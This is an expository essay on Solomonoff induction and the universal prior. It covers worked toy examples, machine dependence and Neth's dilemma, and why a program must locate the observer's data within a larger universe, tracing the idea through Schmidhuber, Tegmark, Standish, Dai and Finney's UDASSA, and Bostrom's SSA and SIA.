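# The universal prior and the observed branch: how to weigh hypotheses when the data is one history

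## The universal prior and one observed history

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It treats a series of observations as a string of bits and assigns a probability to each way the string could continue. The probabilities come from the universal prior, a distribution over strings in which a string is more probable if short computer programs produce it. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas in a November 1960 report and a two-part 1964 journal paper. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning, without the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory. Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the framework rigorous around 1970.

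Some philosophers and physicists now use the universal prior to compare hypotheses about the world as a whole, and such hypotheses can describe far more than anyone sees. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch. Some cosmological theories imply a universe so large that it contains many copies of any given observer. But the observer has only one finite string of data, the observed history. A theory on which everything happens contains that history somewhere, and whether the theory must also specify where depends on how the universal prior works.

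### Data as bits, hypotheses as programs

The theory requires all of an observer's data to be in one string of 0s and 1s. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* argues that this loses no information, since any information can be written in binary and a machine can interleave streams that arrive at the same time, such as sight and sound. A hypothesis is then a program that prints such a string.

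The programs run on a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer with an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for scratch calculations. It reads its input from left to right and never goes back, and it writes its output from left to right and never erases. The output is therefore a history that can only grow, and a program may go on printing forever. Some monotone machines are universal. Given a description of any other monotone machine, followed by that machine's input, a universal machine produces that machine's output. The universal prior is defined using one fixed universal machine, U.

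Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the standard definition of the universal prior M for a string x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all minimal programs p for which U's output begins with x.

A program is minimal if no shorter beginning of it makes U print x. Without that condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly with irrelevant bits on the end. The weight 2^(−length(p)) is the chance of producing p by flipping a fair coin once for each bit, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024. M(x) is the probability that U, with coin flips on its input tape, prints something that starts with x.

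Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, contrasts two ways of being ignorant. One is to treat all histories as equally likely, in which case the past carries no information about the future and the sceptics about induction are right. The universal prior instead treats all descriptions (programs) as equally likely, so histories with short descriptions come up often, and most of those have patterns that continue.

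The probability that y comes next after x is M(xy)/M(x), an ordinary conditional probability, so prediction needs no further principle. Each new bit eliminates the programs that print something else, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

### Six bits, four programs

Suppose that only four short programs on U produce the string 010101. (A real universal machine has infinitely many, but the long ones add little here.) The last of the four copies the rest of its input to the output, using three bits for setup and then one bit of input for each bit of output.

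| Program | Length in bits | Contribution to M(010101) | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 5 | 16/512 | 0 |
| Print 0, then 10 forever | 7 | 4/512 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 9 | 1/512 | 1 |
| Copy the input | 3 + 6 | 1/512 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

The contributions add up to 22/512, or about 0.043, nearly three times the 1/64 that a fair coin would give this string. For the seventh bit, the first two programs put all their weight on 0 and the copying program splits its weight, so the probability of 0 is 20.5/22, or about 93%. If the bit is 1 instead, the two alternating programs, which held over nine-tenths of the weight, are ruled out. The program that switches to 1s then has two-thirds of the remaining weight and the copying program has one-third, so the probability of another 1 is about 83%.

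Unlike the other three programs, which each print one definite sequence, the copying program turns random input into random output, so it amounts to the hypothesis that the data are coin flips. Its weight of 1/512 is the 1/8 for the three bits that set it up, times the 1/64 probability that a fair coin produces 010101.

Every program for U has this form. It opens with a description of some machine T and goes on with T's input. Write P_T(x) for the probability that T, on random input, prints something beginning with x. Grouping the programs by their opening then gives

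M(x) = the sum, over all machine descriptions T, of 2^(−length(T)) × P_T(x).

So M is also a weighted average of probability distributions, and Lang shows that the equality is exact. Drawing a history from M is the same as drawing a set of probabilistic laws, with simple laws favoured, and then using those laws to generate the history. The average includes all computable probability distributions and some defective ones, called semimeasures, whose probabilities add up to less than one because the machine may stop printing. M is itself a semimeasure, since a program that prints 010101 and then nothing adds to M(010101) but not to M(0101010) or M(0101011). *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Solomonoff's fix, which rescales the probabilities at each step and predicts just as well.

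### Dominance

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Applied to the average above, this gives the property that does most of the work in the theory, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes as

M(x) ≥ 2^(−length(T)) × P_T(x), for every machine T and every string x.

This property is called dominance. In the toy example, M gives every six-bit string at least one-eighth of the probability a fair coin gives it, because the coin-flip hypothesis takes three bits to describe. In logarithmic terms, −log2 M(x) measures how surprising x is under M, in bits, and dominance implies that this exceeds the surprise under T by at most the length of T's description, however long x becomes. Someone who knew the true laws from the start would therefore have a total advantage over M of at most a fixed number of bits. For a history that some program prints,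 Hutter derives in *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) that the total error in this measure is at most the length of the program.

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, distinguish three definitions of a universal prior: one by random programs, one by weighted averages, and one that requires only dominance. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports that the first two define the same class of priors, provided the weights in the average are computable. He argues that the theory's guarantees of success follow from dominance, which holds for any positive weights. The proofs do not require the weights to track simplicity in an intuitive sense, so it is unclear what Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler hypotheses are more probable, adds to them. That seems right about the proofs, so anyone who wants to reject a theory of the world because its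 program is too long needs a reason other than the convergence theorems.

### The shortest program and the sum

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Shorthand accounts of Solomonoff induction often replace M(x) with 2^(−K(x)), and as an estimate of the size of M(x) this is reasonable. In his *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), Gács proves that, up to additive constants,

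−log2 M(x) ≤ K(x) ≤ −log2 M(x) + K(length of x).

The extra term on the right is there because a program that halts has to specify where to stop. For a string of n zeros, the program "print 0 forever" counts towards M whatever n is, so M never falls below a fixed value. K is the length of the shortest program that prints exactly n zeros and then stops, which for most n is about log2 n bits. For a history of a million bits, the difference is 20 or 30 bits, apart from the constants.

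K depends only on the shortest program, while M sums the weights of all the programs. Soares, in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, argues that this difference deserves more attention. Suppose the data leave one 4-bit program, which predicts 0, and three 5-bit programs, which predict 1. The shortest program predicts 0, but the sum favours 1, by 3/32 to 2/32. Two 17-bit programs have the same total weight as one 16-bit program. Soares's motive comes from physics. A program that simulates a physical world has to choose an origin for its coordinates and a direction for its axes, which makes it longer. But every other choice gives an equally good program, and summing over all of them makes up for the extra length.

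Soares later accepted a correction from commenters that, for finite strings, the sum over programs that print exactly x differs from K(x) by at most a constant that depends on the programming language. He maintains that the shortest program could still hold only a small share of the total weight, as little as a thousandth if the constant is 10 bits. Lang adds that the correction probably does not extend from strings to hypotheses. The proof for strings needs a procedure for recognising when a program has printed x. For hypotheses, it would need one for recognising when two programs compute the same function, and no general procedure can do that.

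Constant factors of this sort matter for prediction. A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x), so two priors can agree on every string to within a factor of two and still give predictions that differ by a factor of four. Hutter worked out the consequences. Predicting with K fails completely, as the string of zeros shows. After n zeros, continuing with either a 0 or a 1 requires a program that contains the number n, so the two complexities stay within a constant of each other and the predictor never becomes confident of the 0. Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, works better. It is 5 in the toy example, where −log2 M(x) is about 4.5. Km does well on deterministic sequences but can fail on noisy data, partly because lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio of two weights 2^−Km is always a power of two and cannot converge to a probability of one-third. Averaging over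 all the programs removes this restriction.

Most of M's weight often lies on the simplest program that fits the data, but Solomonoff induction shouldn't be defined as choosing that program, because a hypothesis that produces the observed history in many ways may get far more weight than its shortest program alone contributes.

### The choice of machine, and Neth's dilemma

The program lengths in the table were stipulated. On a different universal machine, "print 010101, then 1 forever" might take five bits and "print 01 forever" nine. Swapping those two lengths and leaving the rest unchanged raises the probability that the seventh bit is 1 from 7% to 75%. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls such perverse machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue", which applies to emeralds that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Goodman's point was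 that simplicity depends on the language. A universal machine is a language, and the theory provides no way to identify the natural ones.

Defenders reply that the choice of universal machine eventually stops mattering. Any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a prefix of fixed length, so each machine's prior dominates every other's. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the predictions of any two such priors (after rescaling into proper probabilities) converge almost surely as the data accumulate. This result concerns the long run, and Sterkenburg points out that for any string fixed in advance, one can choose two universal machines that disagree about its complexity by any amount.

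The second problem is that nobody can compute M. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print x, and no general method determines whether it will. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length(p)) to a running total whenever a program p prints x. That total only rises, and it approaches M(x) from below. Predictions are harder to approximate because they are ratios. Finding another program that adds to the denominator can lower the estimate, and nobody knows at any stage how close it is to the true value. The usual reply is that M is an ideal that computable methods approximate more or less well.

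Neth argues that these two replies undermine each other, using a construction by Hilary Putnam from 1963. Given any computable method of prediction, we can build a sequence against it. At each step, we compute the method's probability for 1, then write 1 if that probability is below one-half and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the method is. Yet the method never gives the actual next bit a probability above one-half, so it gives the whole sequence probability zero. Every computable approximation to M therefore rules out some computable pattern in advance. Two approximations may rule out different patterns, and then the condition for the convergence theorem fails. Neth cites a result of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that such a pair can, with positive probability, move towards maximal disagreement as they learn from the same evidence. One could admit only approximations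 that rule out the same patterns, but that would still exclude some computable patterns before seeing any data, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. The convergence reply therefore relies on a method no one can use, and replacing that method with a computable approximation removes the assurance that the choice of machine stops mattering.

Researchers have proposed several ways around the machine problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one reference machine as a convention and account separately for the interpreters that individuals add to it. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) set out a model in which a statistical claim counts only if it holds for every universal machine. Sterkenburg doubts that any argument for a preferred machine can come from within the theory, since the theory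 justifies all machines equally. He suspects that such arguments are really arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

When M is used to compare theories of the universe, machine dependence is a greater worry than uncomputability, since nobody proposes to run the calculation. In the toy example, "print 01 forever" and "print 0, then 10 forever" agree on every bit they will ever print, so no data can change the 4 to 1 odds between them, which come entirely from the choice of machine. Convergence does not help here because it concerns predictions, and the two hypotheses make the same ones. A verdict between two such theories is therefore fragile if it rests on a few dozen bits. An argument is sturdier if it relies on a penalty in bits that grows with the length of the observed history, because the difference between any two fixed machines does not grow.

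### Occurring somewhere and being observed

We can add one more program to the table, which prints every finite string one after another in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. This program is short, and if it takes six bits, it would have a weight of 8/512, more than every program in the table except the first. Its output begins 0100011011, which differs from 010101 at the fourth bit, so it contributes nothing to M(010101), even though 010101 appears later in the output, first at the 55th bit and then infinitely often.

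If we relaxed the definition to count every program whose output contains x anywhere, the all-strings program would keep its full 8/512 whatever the observer saw, because every possible string occurs in its output. It also wouldn't predict anything. Given this program, "0101010 occurs" and "0101011 occurs" are both certain, so their probabilities add up to two, which is possible because both statements can be true. Predicting the seventh bit requires mutually exclusive alternatives, such as "the next bit I see is 0" and "the next bit I see is 1".

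"This string occurs somewhere" and "this string is what I observe" are different data, and the all-strings program satisfies only the first. It can satisfy the second too if we add an instruction to discard the first 54 bits and print from there. This instruction is a locator, the part of a program that specifies where, among the things a hypothesis describes, the data come from. The locator makes the program longer. The number 54 has six binary digits, as many as the string it locates, and the program must also mark where the number ends. In general, the entry for a string of length n lies roughly n × 2^n bits from the start of the list of all strings, so its address takes about n + log2 n bits to write, slightly more than the string itself. Programs that compute every possible universe also need a locator, which similarly adds to their length.

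Lang applies this to physics. An observer never sees the whole history of the universe, so the hypothesis that enters Solomonoff induction has to produce that observer's data exactly, and it consists of a description of the universe together with the observer's location in time and space. McQueen and Müller describe the same division as the received view of what a person is: a pattern that exists in some world, plus self-locating information about where and when in that world the pattern is. (Their paper debates a view that drops the second part altogether.)

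One can doubt that the second part should count against a theory. The definition of M requires the output to begin with x, but a definition cannot settle what counts as evidence for a law of nature. An astronomer who proposes a law for all galaxies does not usually consider it less probable because there are many galaxies and she lives in only one. Yet without some such requirement, the program that prints everything beats almost every rival, and no observation can be evidence against it.

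## 1996 to 2005: describing every universe, then weighting every experience

In the mid-1990s, two scientists saw it as a merit that describing everything takes little information. The cosmologist Max Tegmark (1996), in *Does the Universe in Fact Contain Almost No Information?*, argued that a very short description is enough for the universe as a whole. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, argued that it takes less information to compute all possible universes than to compute one. Neither argument counts the information needed to pick out what an observer sees. From 1998, members of an internet mailing list worked on this problem, and some ended up applying the universal prior to experiences instead of universes.

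### The program that runs all programs

Schmidhuber imagines a Great Programmer who runs every possible universe, meaning every computable one, on one big computer. Each universe moves in discrete time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. A universe's history is a sequence of these bit strings, separated by commas and starting with the big bang. A program computes a universe if it prints its history.

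The Great Programmer lists all the programs, shortest first. He can't run them one after another, because some never halt and the first of those would block every program after it. Schmidhuber instead uses a schedule called dovetailing, which gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on. Program 1 gets half of all the steps, program 2 a quarter and program 10 one in 1,024. Every program gets some share, so the machine eventually reaches every time step of every computable universe. The inhabitants notice no delay, because their clocks are part of the computation.

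This master program consists of a routine that lists programs, an interpreter that runs them, and the schedule. It contains no facts about any particular universe, so it is short, however much it prints.

A counting argument shows that most single universes need programs far longer than the master program. There are 2^n histories of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. So fewer than one history in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the history itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter. (Schmidhuber's own alphabet has three symbols, which changes the numbers but not the argument.) There are uncountably many infinite histories but only countably many programs, so almost no infinite history has a program at all. Schmidhuber sums up the result as "More is less!", because the master program has a fixed length,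 while the shortest description of an arbitrary history is about as long as the history.

Our own universe is regular enough that physicists can write its laws down briefly, and every electron appears to behave like every other. But a full description of its history must also include noise. Quantum theory gives only the probabilities of measurement outcomes, so each actual outcome adds information that the laws and the initial state don't contain. A good code shortens the description by using few bits for probable outcomes and many for improbable ones. If one outcome has a probability of 90% and the alternative 10%, recording the result takes a little under half a bit on average. The total still grows for as long as the universe runs.

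The Great Programmer avoids it by computing every outcome, and Schmidhuber points out that this yields the many-worlds interpretation as a by-product. In this picture, some programs print the same history up to a certain step and different histories after it, so nothing really splits.

The master program, which computes every universe, saves length compared with a program that computes a single noisy universe. A universe with simple laws and no noise has a short program of its own, possibly shorter than the master program, in which case computing everything would save nothing.

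### Tegmark's universe without information

Tegmark reached a similar conclusion from physics. He assumes that the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state (or wave function) changes over time, holds for every isolated system, including the universe. Under this assumption, measurement never collapses the wave function to a single outcome. He also assumes that the universe began in a simple state that was the same in every place and direction. A program that contains this initial state and the equation then specifies the state of the universe today, and it can be short even if it would take extremely long to run.

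Tegmark explains why the universe nonetheless looks complicated. The uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly smooth beginning, just as it rules out balancing a pencil on its tip forever. The early state was a superposition, or combination, of many slightly uneven distributions of matter. Gravity amplified the differences, and today's wave function combines states in which the Earth formed here, a metre further north, and in countless other places. The wave function as a whole is still symmetric because it includes all the shifted versions with equal weight. But each observer sees only one of them because of decoherence, the process by which contact with the surroundings stops the alternatives from affecting one another.

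Tegmark compares this with two mathematical objects. The first is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed fractal image that a short program draws by repeatedly replacing a number z with z² + c. Its complexity is only apparent, because the program reproduces every point of it. The second is the uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1, which is also simple to describe, although a single number drawn from it almost always has infinitely many digits and no shorter description. An observer's branch is like such a number, which is truly complex even though the set it came from is simple.

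In his laboratory example, a physicist named Angélica measures the spins of n silver atoms, each equally likely to be up or down, and writes 1 for up and 0 for down. On the no-collapse view, the final state contains an Angélica for each of the 2^n possible records. For a thousand atoms, that state can be described by specifying the apparatus and the number 1,000. Describing one Angélica's record almost certainly takes about a thousand more bits.

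*Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a 2001 reply to Tegmark, raised physical objections, including the evaporation of black holes. These objections concern whether the description of the whole stays short, but even if it does, Angélica's thousand bits remain.

### The missing information comes back

A program that prints this Angélica's record can begin with the short description of all the records, but it must then pick one of 2^1000 alternatives, which takes 1,000 bits. Using the Great Programmer's list doesn't save bits either. A program of L bits has roughly 2^L programs ahead of it in the list, so writing down its position takes about L bits. "Run everything and keep the output of program number k" is therefore longer than program k by about the length of the master program.

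Whether this matters depends on the question. The description of the whole fully describes what exists, and Schmidhuber calls it the more attractive description on aesthetic grounds. But it can't be used to predict what Angélica's next atom will do without some way of weighting the alternatives.

To find out whether a short algorithm runs our universe, Schmidhuber applies the universal prior to the history of the universe so far, treated as one string. Short programs have most of the weight, and our history is regular enough to have come from a fairly short one, so the algorithm is probably short, and we may hope that the future will stay regular. The weight of a universe depends on the length of its own program, and each bit of noise halves that weight. Schmidhuber does not use the master program to make predictions, so the ease of running every universe does not affect the calculation.

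### Noise that only looks random

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber reasons that a history containing truly random noise is less probable because it takes a longer program to compute. A pseudorandom generator, however, is a short program whose output looks random. The second billion binary digits of π also look random, and a very short algorithm computes them. If a pseudorandom generator supplies the outcomes of quantum measurements, the whole history of the universe has a short program. Schmidhuber therefore expects undiscovered patterns in the timing of neutron decays and in measurements on distant entangled particles. He suggests that nobody has found such patterns because nobody has searched systematically.

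The universal prior alone doesn't support this. Any particular noisy history is extremely improbable, but there are so many that together they keep a substantial share of the weight. The hypothesis that the data are coin flips takes only a few bits to state. Schmidhuber grants that, under one of the more general priors he studies, the combined probability of the most complex universes does not shrink to zero, so an observer could well live in one.

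His firm prediction depends on an extra assumption, which he calls the speed prior. It makes the probability of a universe inversely proportional to the resources needed to compute it. His reason is that any Great Programmer would have limited computing resources. The speed prior also implies that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it already has is at most 2^−n, provided that its early states weren't unusually hard to compute. Readers who see no reason to believe in such a programmer needn't expect a pattern in neutron decay. The prediction is also hard to refute. Schmidhuber concedes that there is no known limit on how long the search might take, and that gaps in the data can hide even a simple rule, as when the numbers from 1 to 100 are known only from a sample like 7, 19, 54, 57.

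The two papers are also in tension. If the noise in our universe is pseudorandom, a short program can compute our universe alone, and a program that computes every universe would be little or no shorter.

On observers, the 2000 paper asks, "In which universe am I?" Schmidhuber's answer is an application of Bayes' theorem. For any universe x that contains a given observer,

P(the observer is in x) = P(x) / (the sum of P(z) over all universes z that contain the observer).

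So the existence of the observer works as a filter. It excludes universes that don't contain the observer and leaves the prior weights of the others unchanged, even where the observer is only a few lines in an immense amount of junk. This is a serious gap, because the master program is itself on the Great Programmer's list. Schmidhuber remarks that some universes will contain Great Programmers of their own, who run all universes again. If containing the observer is enough, the formula would favour the master program's output, which contains every observer and comes from a very short program. Everything happens in that universe, so it predicts no more than the list of all strings does.

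A later passage in the paper suggests a solution. Identical observers may arise in many of the computed universes, and Schmidhuber says that the most likely instances of an observer depend on the fastest way of computing that observer. This approach gives weight to whatever produces the observer, so a universe matters only as a means of producing that observer.

### Standish makes the observer the machine

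In *Why Occam's Razor*, the mathematician Russell Standish derives Occam's razor without the Great Programmer's computer. He starts with all infinite bit strings, each equally likely and each a possible description of a world. The whole collection contains no information, since it leaves every bit open. An observer reads a finite number of bits and gives them a meaning, so Standish represents the observer as a function O from strings to meanings. Strings that differ only in the bits O never reads, the "don't care" bits, have the same meaning. If O reads n bits to arrive at a meaning, a fraction 2^−n of all strings share it. Worlds that take fewer bits to describe therefore occupy more of the collection, and an observer should expect to be in one of the simplest worlds that can support observers.

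Standish had sketched the idea on the mailing list in July 1999, in a post called *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*. The white rabbit, taken from Lewis Carroll, stands for an objection to any theory on which everything exists. If some universes are orderly until tomorrow and absurd from then on, we need a reason to trust that ours is different. Standish replies that absurdities take many bits to describe. A description of air molecules coming together as a fire-breathing dragon would have to fix the states of about 10^30 molecules, and only a minute fraction of strings do that.

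Coin flips on an input tape produce equally likely infinite strings, so if O is a universal machine, Standish's weights are a form of the universal prior. Schmidhuber needs one machine for the whole of reality, and nothing determines which one. Standish instead lets the machine represent the observer's way of interpreting data. But he has to take that observer as given, and an observer with a perverse O would count perverse worlds as simple. And although the whole collection contains zero information, an observer who has read n significant bits has narrowed it down to a fraction 2^−n, which takes n bits of information.

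### Dai's four candidates

Wei Dai, the cryptographer who proposed b-money, founded the mailing list in January 1998. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. His suggested topics included the right prior for "the universe that I am in", and his suggested readings included Schmidhuber's paper.

By June, Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, was looking instead for a probability measure over "observer-instants", which list members later called observer-moments. He considered two ways to weight observer-moments once worlds are weighted by the universal prior. One gives each observer-moment the full weight of its world, and the other divides that weight equally among the world's observer-moments.

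In a made-up example, a lawful world has a 20-bit program and contains four observer-moments, one of which is yours. A counting world has a 10-bit program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on up to some huge number. Those numbers include encodings of 2^40 observer-moments, one of which matches yours. If each moment gets the full weight of its world, the counting world contributes 2^−10 to your experience and the lawful world 2^−20, so your experience is probably one of the encodings in the counting world. If each world's weight is divided equally among its moments, the contributions are 2^−50 and 2^−22, and the lawful world contributes over 200 million times as much as the counting world. Dai dismissed the full-weight rule at once because counting worlds would dominate it. He kept the sharing rule as a candidate, but it requires someone to decide what counts as an observer and to count them all,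 and it breaks down if a world contains infinitely many.

Dai's remaining two candidates assign probabilities to experiences directly, without first weighting worlds. The third encodes each observer-moment as a finite string and makes its probability proportional to the universal prior of that string. The fourth applies the same idea to the programs that print such strings, and it gives the same probabilities for what one observes now. Under both, worlds matter only because computing one may be a convenient way for a program to produce the experience. He noted that this approach depends less on how one defines an observer.

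### Creating a mind and finding it

The full proposal came out of a puzzle about copies. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, asked about a computer that runs a conscious program while a second computer copies its state after every operation. There is one computation but two copies of the information, so does the second computer add to the measure of the experience? *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates what seems to be his first statement of the new theory to 21 January 1999, a week later in the same thread.

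The programmer Hal Finney (1999) explained it to the list that month in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*. On Finney's reading, Dai adds the information needed to locate a mind in a program's output to the information needed to create it. A counting program eventually prints the pattern of any given mind, but the pattern's address in the output is about as long as the pattern itself, so it doesn't follow that we are probably the product of such a program.

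The same accounting applies within a single universe. In a vat of water as large as a brain, some selection of molecular collisions matches the firing of Finney's neurons while he thinks. But a program that picked out the right collisions would practically have to simulate the neurons itself, so the water contributes almost nothing to his experience. On this view, the question is how much a system contributes to a given mind, not whether it is conscious. Dai later claimed that his theory has the advantage of not needing to define when a physical system carries out a computation. Finney (1999), in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin*, called the approach promising but noted that it gives up a standard premise of computational theories of mind, that it doesn't matter what the computer is made of or how it works.

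One can reasonably doubt that an experience counts for less because it is hard to find. Finney felt this doubt himself, because mental activity seems to be an inner quality, and a string should be equally conscious whether or not there is noise around it. He answered that anyone who already gives more weight to minds from short programs has no good reason to object to a similar penalty for being hard to locate. This argument appeals to consistency, so it gives someone who rejects weighting by program length no reason to accept the penalty.

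### Finney's summary: UDASSA

Finney (July 2005) stated the view compactly in *UD + ASSA*. The name, later shortened to UDASSA, stands for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. Finney defines the parts on his web page *Summary of UDASSA* as follows.

- **The universal distribution** is the universal prior. Finney calls the probability it gives to a bit string the "measure" of that string.
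- **An observer-moment** is a stretch of conscious experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes within it.
- **The absolute self-selection assumption** is that you should think of your present observer-moment as a random selection from all observer-moments. The ordinary self-sampling assumption makes the selection among observers.

The distribution describes what exists, and for Finney only patterns of information exist, such as numbers, programs, universes and observers. The assumption connects the distribution to experience by holding that you are more likely to be a pattern with high measure, a principle he admits is vague. Taken literally, this principle suggests that you might be the number 3, which has a far shorter program than any person. Finney replies by restricting attention to patterns roughly like us in nature and complexity.

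In Solomonoff induction the string is a record that grows, and the theory predicts the next bit. In UDASSA the string is a complete encoding of one moment, so a program has to print that string and nothing else. To predict a coin toss, UDASSA compares the measure of moments in which an observer remembers the toss and sees heads with the measure of those in which an observer remembers it and sees tails. Finney left open how one moment leads to the next. Dai, writing in the 1999 thread, had been willing to say that consciousness doesn't flow at all. He had also argued that the random-selection premise couldn't support new conclusions, because you already know who you are. In his view it could only explain why you are a person on a planet rather than, say, a brief arrangement of air molecules, while Finney also wanted predictions from it.

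The theory starts from experiences alone, so it also needs a reason to believe in an external world. Finney (2005) gives one in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*. A program that stored an observer-moment outright would be about as long as the compressed experience. A two-part program could instead compute a universe from simple laws and a simple beginning, in which observers evolve, and then locate the observer-moment in the output and print it. Finney guesses that this is by far the shortest way to produce anything as complex as an experience. If so, most of the measure of your present experience comes from a program that computes a lawful universe containing you.

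Some arithmetic makes the guess plausible. The observable universe has room for about 3 × 10^83 regions the size of a brain, so specifying one takes fewer than 280 bits. Specifying a tenth of a second in 13.8 billion years takes another 62. If an experience took a million bits to write out, that would leave plenty of bits for the laws of physics. The uncertain part is the program that translates a brain's physical state into a standard code for experiences. Nobody has written one, and the two-part route is the shortest only if this program is much shorter than the written-out experience.

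If the guess is right, UDASSA keeps most of the appeal of Dai's sharing rule. Picking one of N equally easy-to-locate moments takes about log2 N bits, so each moment gets about 1/N of the world's weight. UDASSA doesn't require counting observers, and it still works in an infinite world because moments that take more bits to locate get less weight. Later writers made the locator an explicit part of a theory's length, and others objected to Finney's claim that exact copies of an experience add to its measure.

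### Finney's predictions and worries

Finney listed several predictions. The laws of physics should fit into a fairly simple program, and there should not be a much simpler program that produces observers nearly as easily. The universe should be no bigger than it has to be for people to exist. There should not be vastly more aliens than humans, or vastly more people in the future than are alive now. The prediction about size is weaker than it sounds, because doubling a universe's volume without adding observers carries a penalty of one bit. A universe a thousand times too large would lose only 10 bits.

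Finney acknowledged that the universal distribution gives probability zero to a world containing an uncomputable device, such as one that determines which programs halt. Dai had questioned whether anyone should be certain that no such world exists. Finney also worried about the choice of universal machine, because if one machine makes heads more likely and another makes tails more likely, they can't both be right about what people experience. He hoped that one machine would eventually turn out to be the obvious choice. The usual defence, that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate, doesn't directly help here, because it applies to one growing sequence and an observer-moment is a single finished string.

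Finney's largest worry was an objection he credited to Dai, based on the many-worlds interpretation. If the universe branches at every quantum event, it is exponentially larger than a universe with one history, and an observer is a correspondingly tiny part of it. The locator becomes enormous, so such a universe contributes almost nothing to anyone's measure. Finney considered whether most branches might contain the same people, but preferred to suppose that our measure comes from universes in which the wave function actually collapses. But a program for truly random collapses would be just as enormous, because it would have to contain a random bit for each one. The program stays short only if a pseudorandom generator produces the collapses. This led Finney to Schmidhuber's universe, in which a small seed from before the big bang determines every apparently chance event in every life. He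 called this the "really weird part" of the solution.

By this accounting, many-worlds does no worse than a theory with truly random collapses, since the bits that locate the branch are the same bits that record the outcomes. It does worse only than a theory in which a short program generates the quantum noise, and Schmidhuber acknowledged that there was no evidence of such a program.

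## 2000 to 2014: is the evidence that someone sees this, or that I see it?

Dai and Finney penalized a theory for the bits it takes to find an observer. Philosophers and cosmologists encountered the same problem as a question about evidence, without using programs. When an observer sees D, the evidence could be "someone sees D" or "I see D". The difference doesn't matter if the world has only one observer, but in a very large universe it determines whether observations can test a theory at all.

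### Freak observers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, studied cases in which the way we collect data limits what we can infer from the data. One of his examples is a net that can't catch fish shorter than 20 cm. A hundred long fish from that net are no evidence that the lake lacks short ones. Our existence filters data in a similar way, since nobody observes a place where observers can't live.

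His 2002 book posed the harder problem of freak observers. In a large enough universe, black holes emit brains in every possible state, and clouds of gas occasionally condense into brains by chance, so somebody makes every possible observation. The statistician Radford Neal points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that ordinary mistakes are enough to raise the same problem. Almost any measurement has at least one chance in a billion of being wrong because of bad equipment, incompetence or fraud. If the universe has more than a billion inhabited planets, many observers have been badly misled.

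If the universe is vast, it is nearly certain that someone has measured the cosmic background radiation and found it uneven, whether or not it is. Every theory of a vast universe therefore gives this statement a probability close to one, so the statement can't favour one such theory over another. The program that prints all strings is the extreme case, because its output includes every possible record of observations.

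### SSA and SIA on one set of numbers

Bostrom's remedy is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. This is the group you count yourself among, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The probability of seeing D is then the fraction of the class that sees D. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Bostrom rejects, your existence is evidence that observers are numerous, so you multiply each theory's prior probability by the number of observers it puts in the class.

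Suppose you measure the background temperature as 3 degrees, and that before the measurement two theories were equally probable. On the small theory, the temperature is 3 degrees, and 900 of the 1,000 observers measure it correctly. On the large theory, the temperature is 5 degrees, and 1,000 of the million observers measure 3 by mistake.

| Rule | Small theory | Large theory | Odds, small to large |
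|---|---|---|---|
| Someone measures 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SSA | 900/1,000 | 1,000/1,000,000 | 900 to 1 |
| SSA, if the small theory has 99,000 more class members who measure nothing | 900/100,000 | 1,000/1,000,000 | 9 to 1 |
| SSA and SIA together | 900 | 1,000 | 9 to 10 |

Under SSA, the measurement counts as evidence again, but the result changes by a factor of 100 when the class expands to include some beings who never measured anything. Neal shows that using both assumptions removes this dependence, because the size of the class cancels and only the number of observers who share your data matters. But in this example the large theory comes out slightly ahead, even though it implies that your measurement is a one-in-a-thousand mistake.

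Bostrom's main case against SIA is an extreme version of this result. A presumptuous philosopher compares a theory that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species with a theory that it contains ten. Applying SIA, he favours the first by a trillion to one before any experiment. Almost no experiment could change his mind, because the chance that the experimenters made a mistake or cheated is far greater than one in a trillion.

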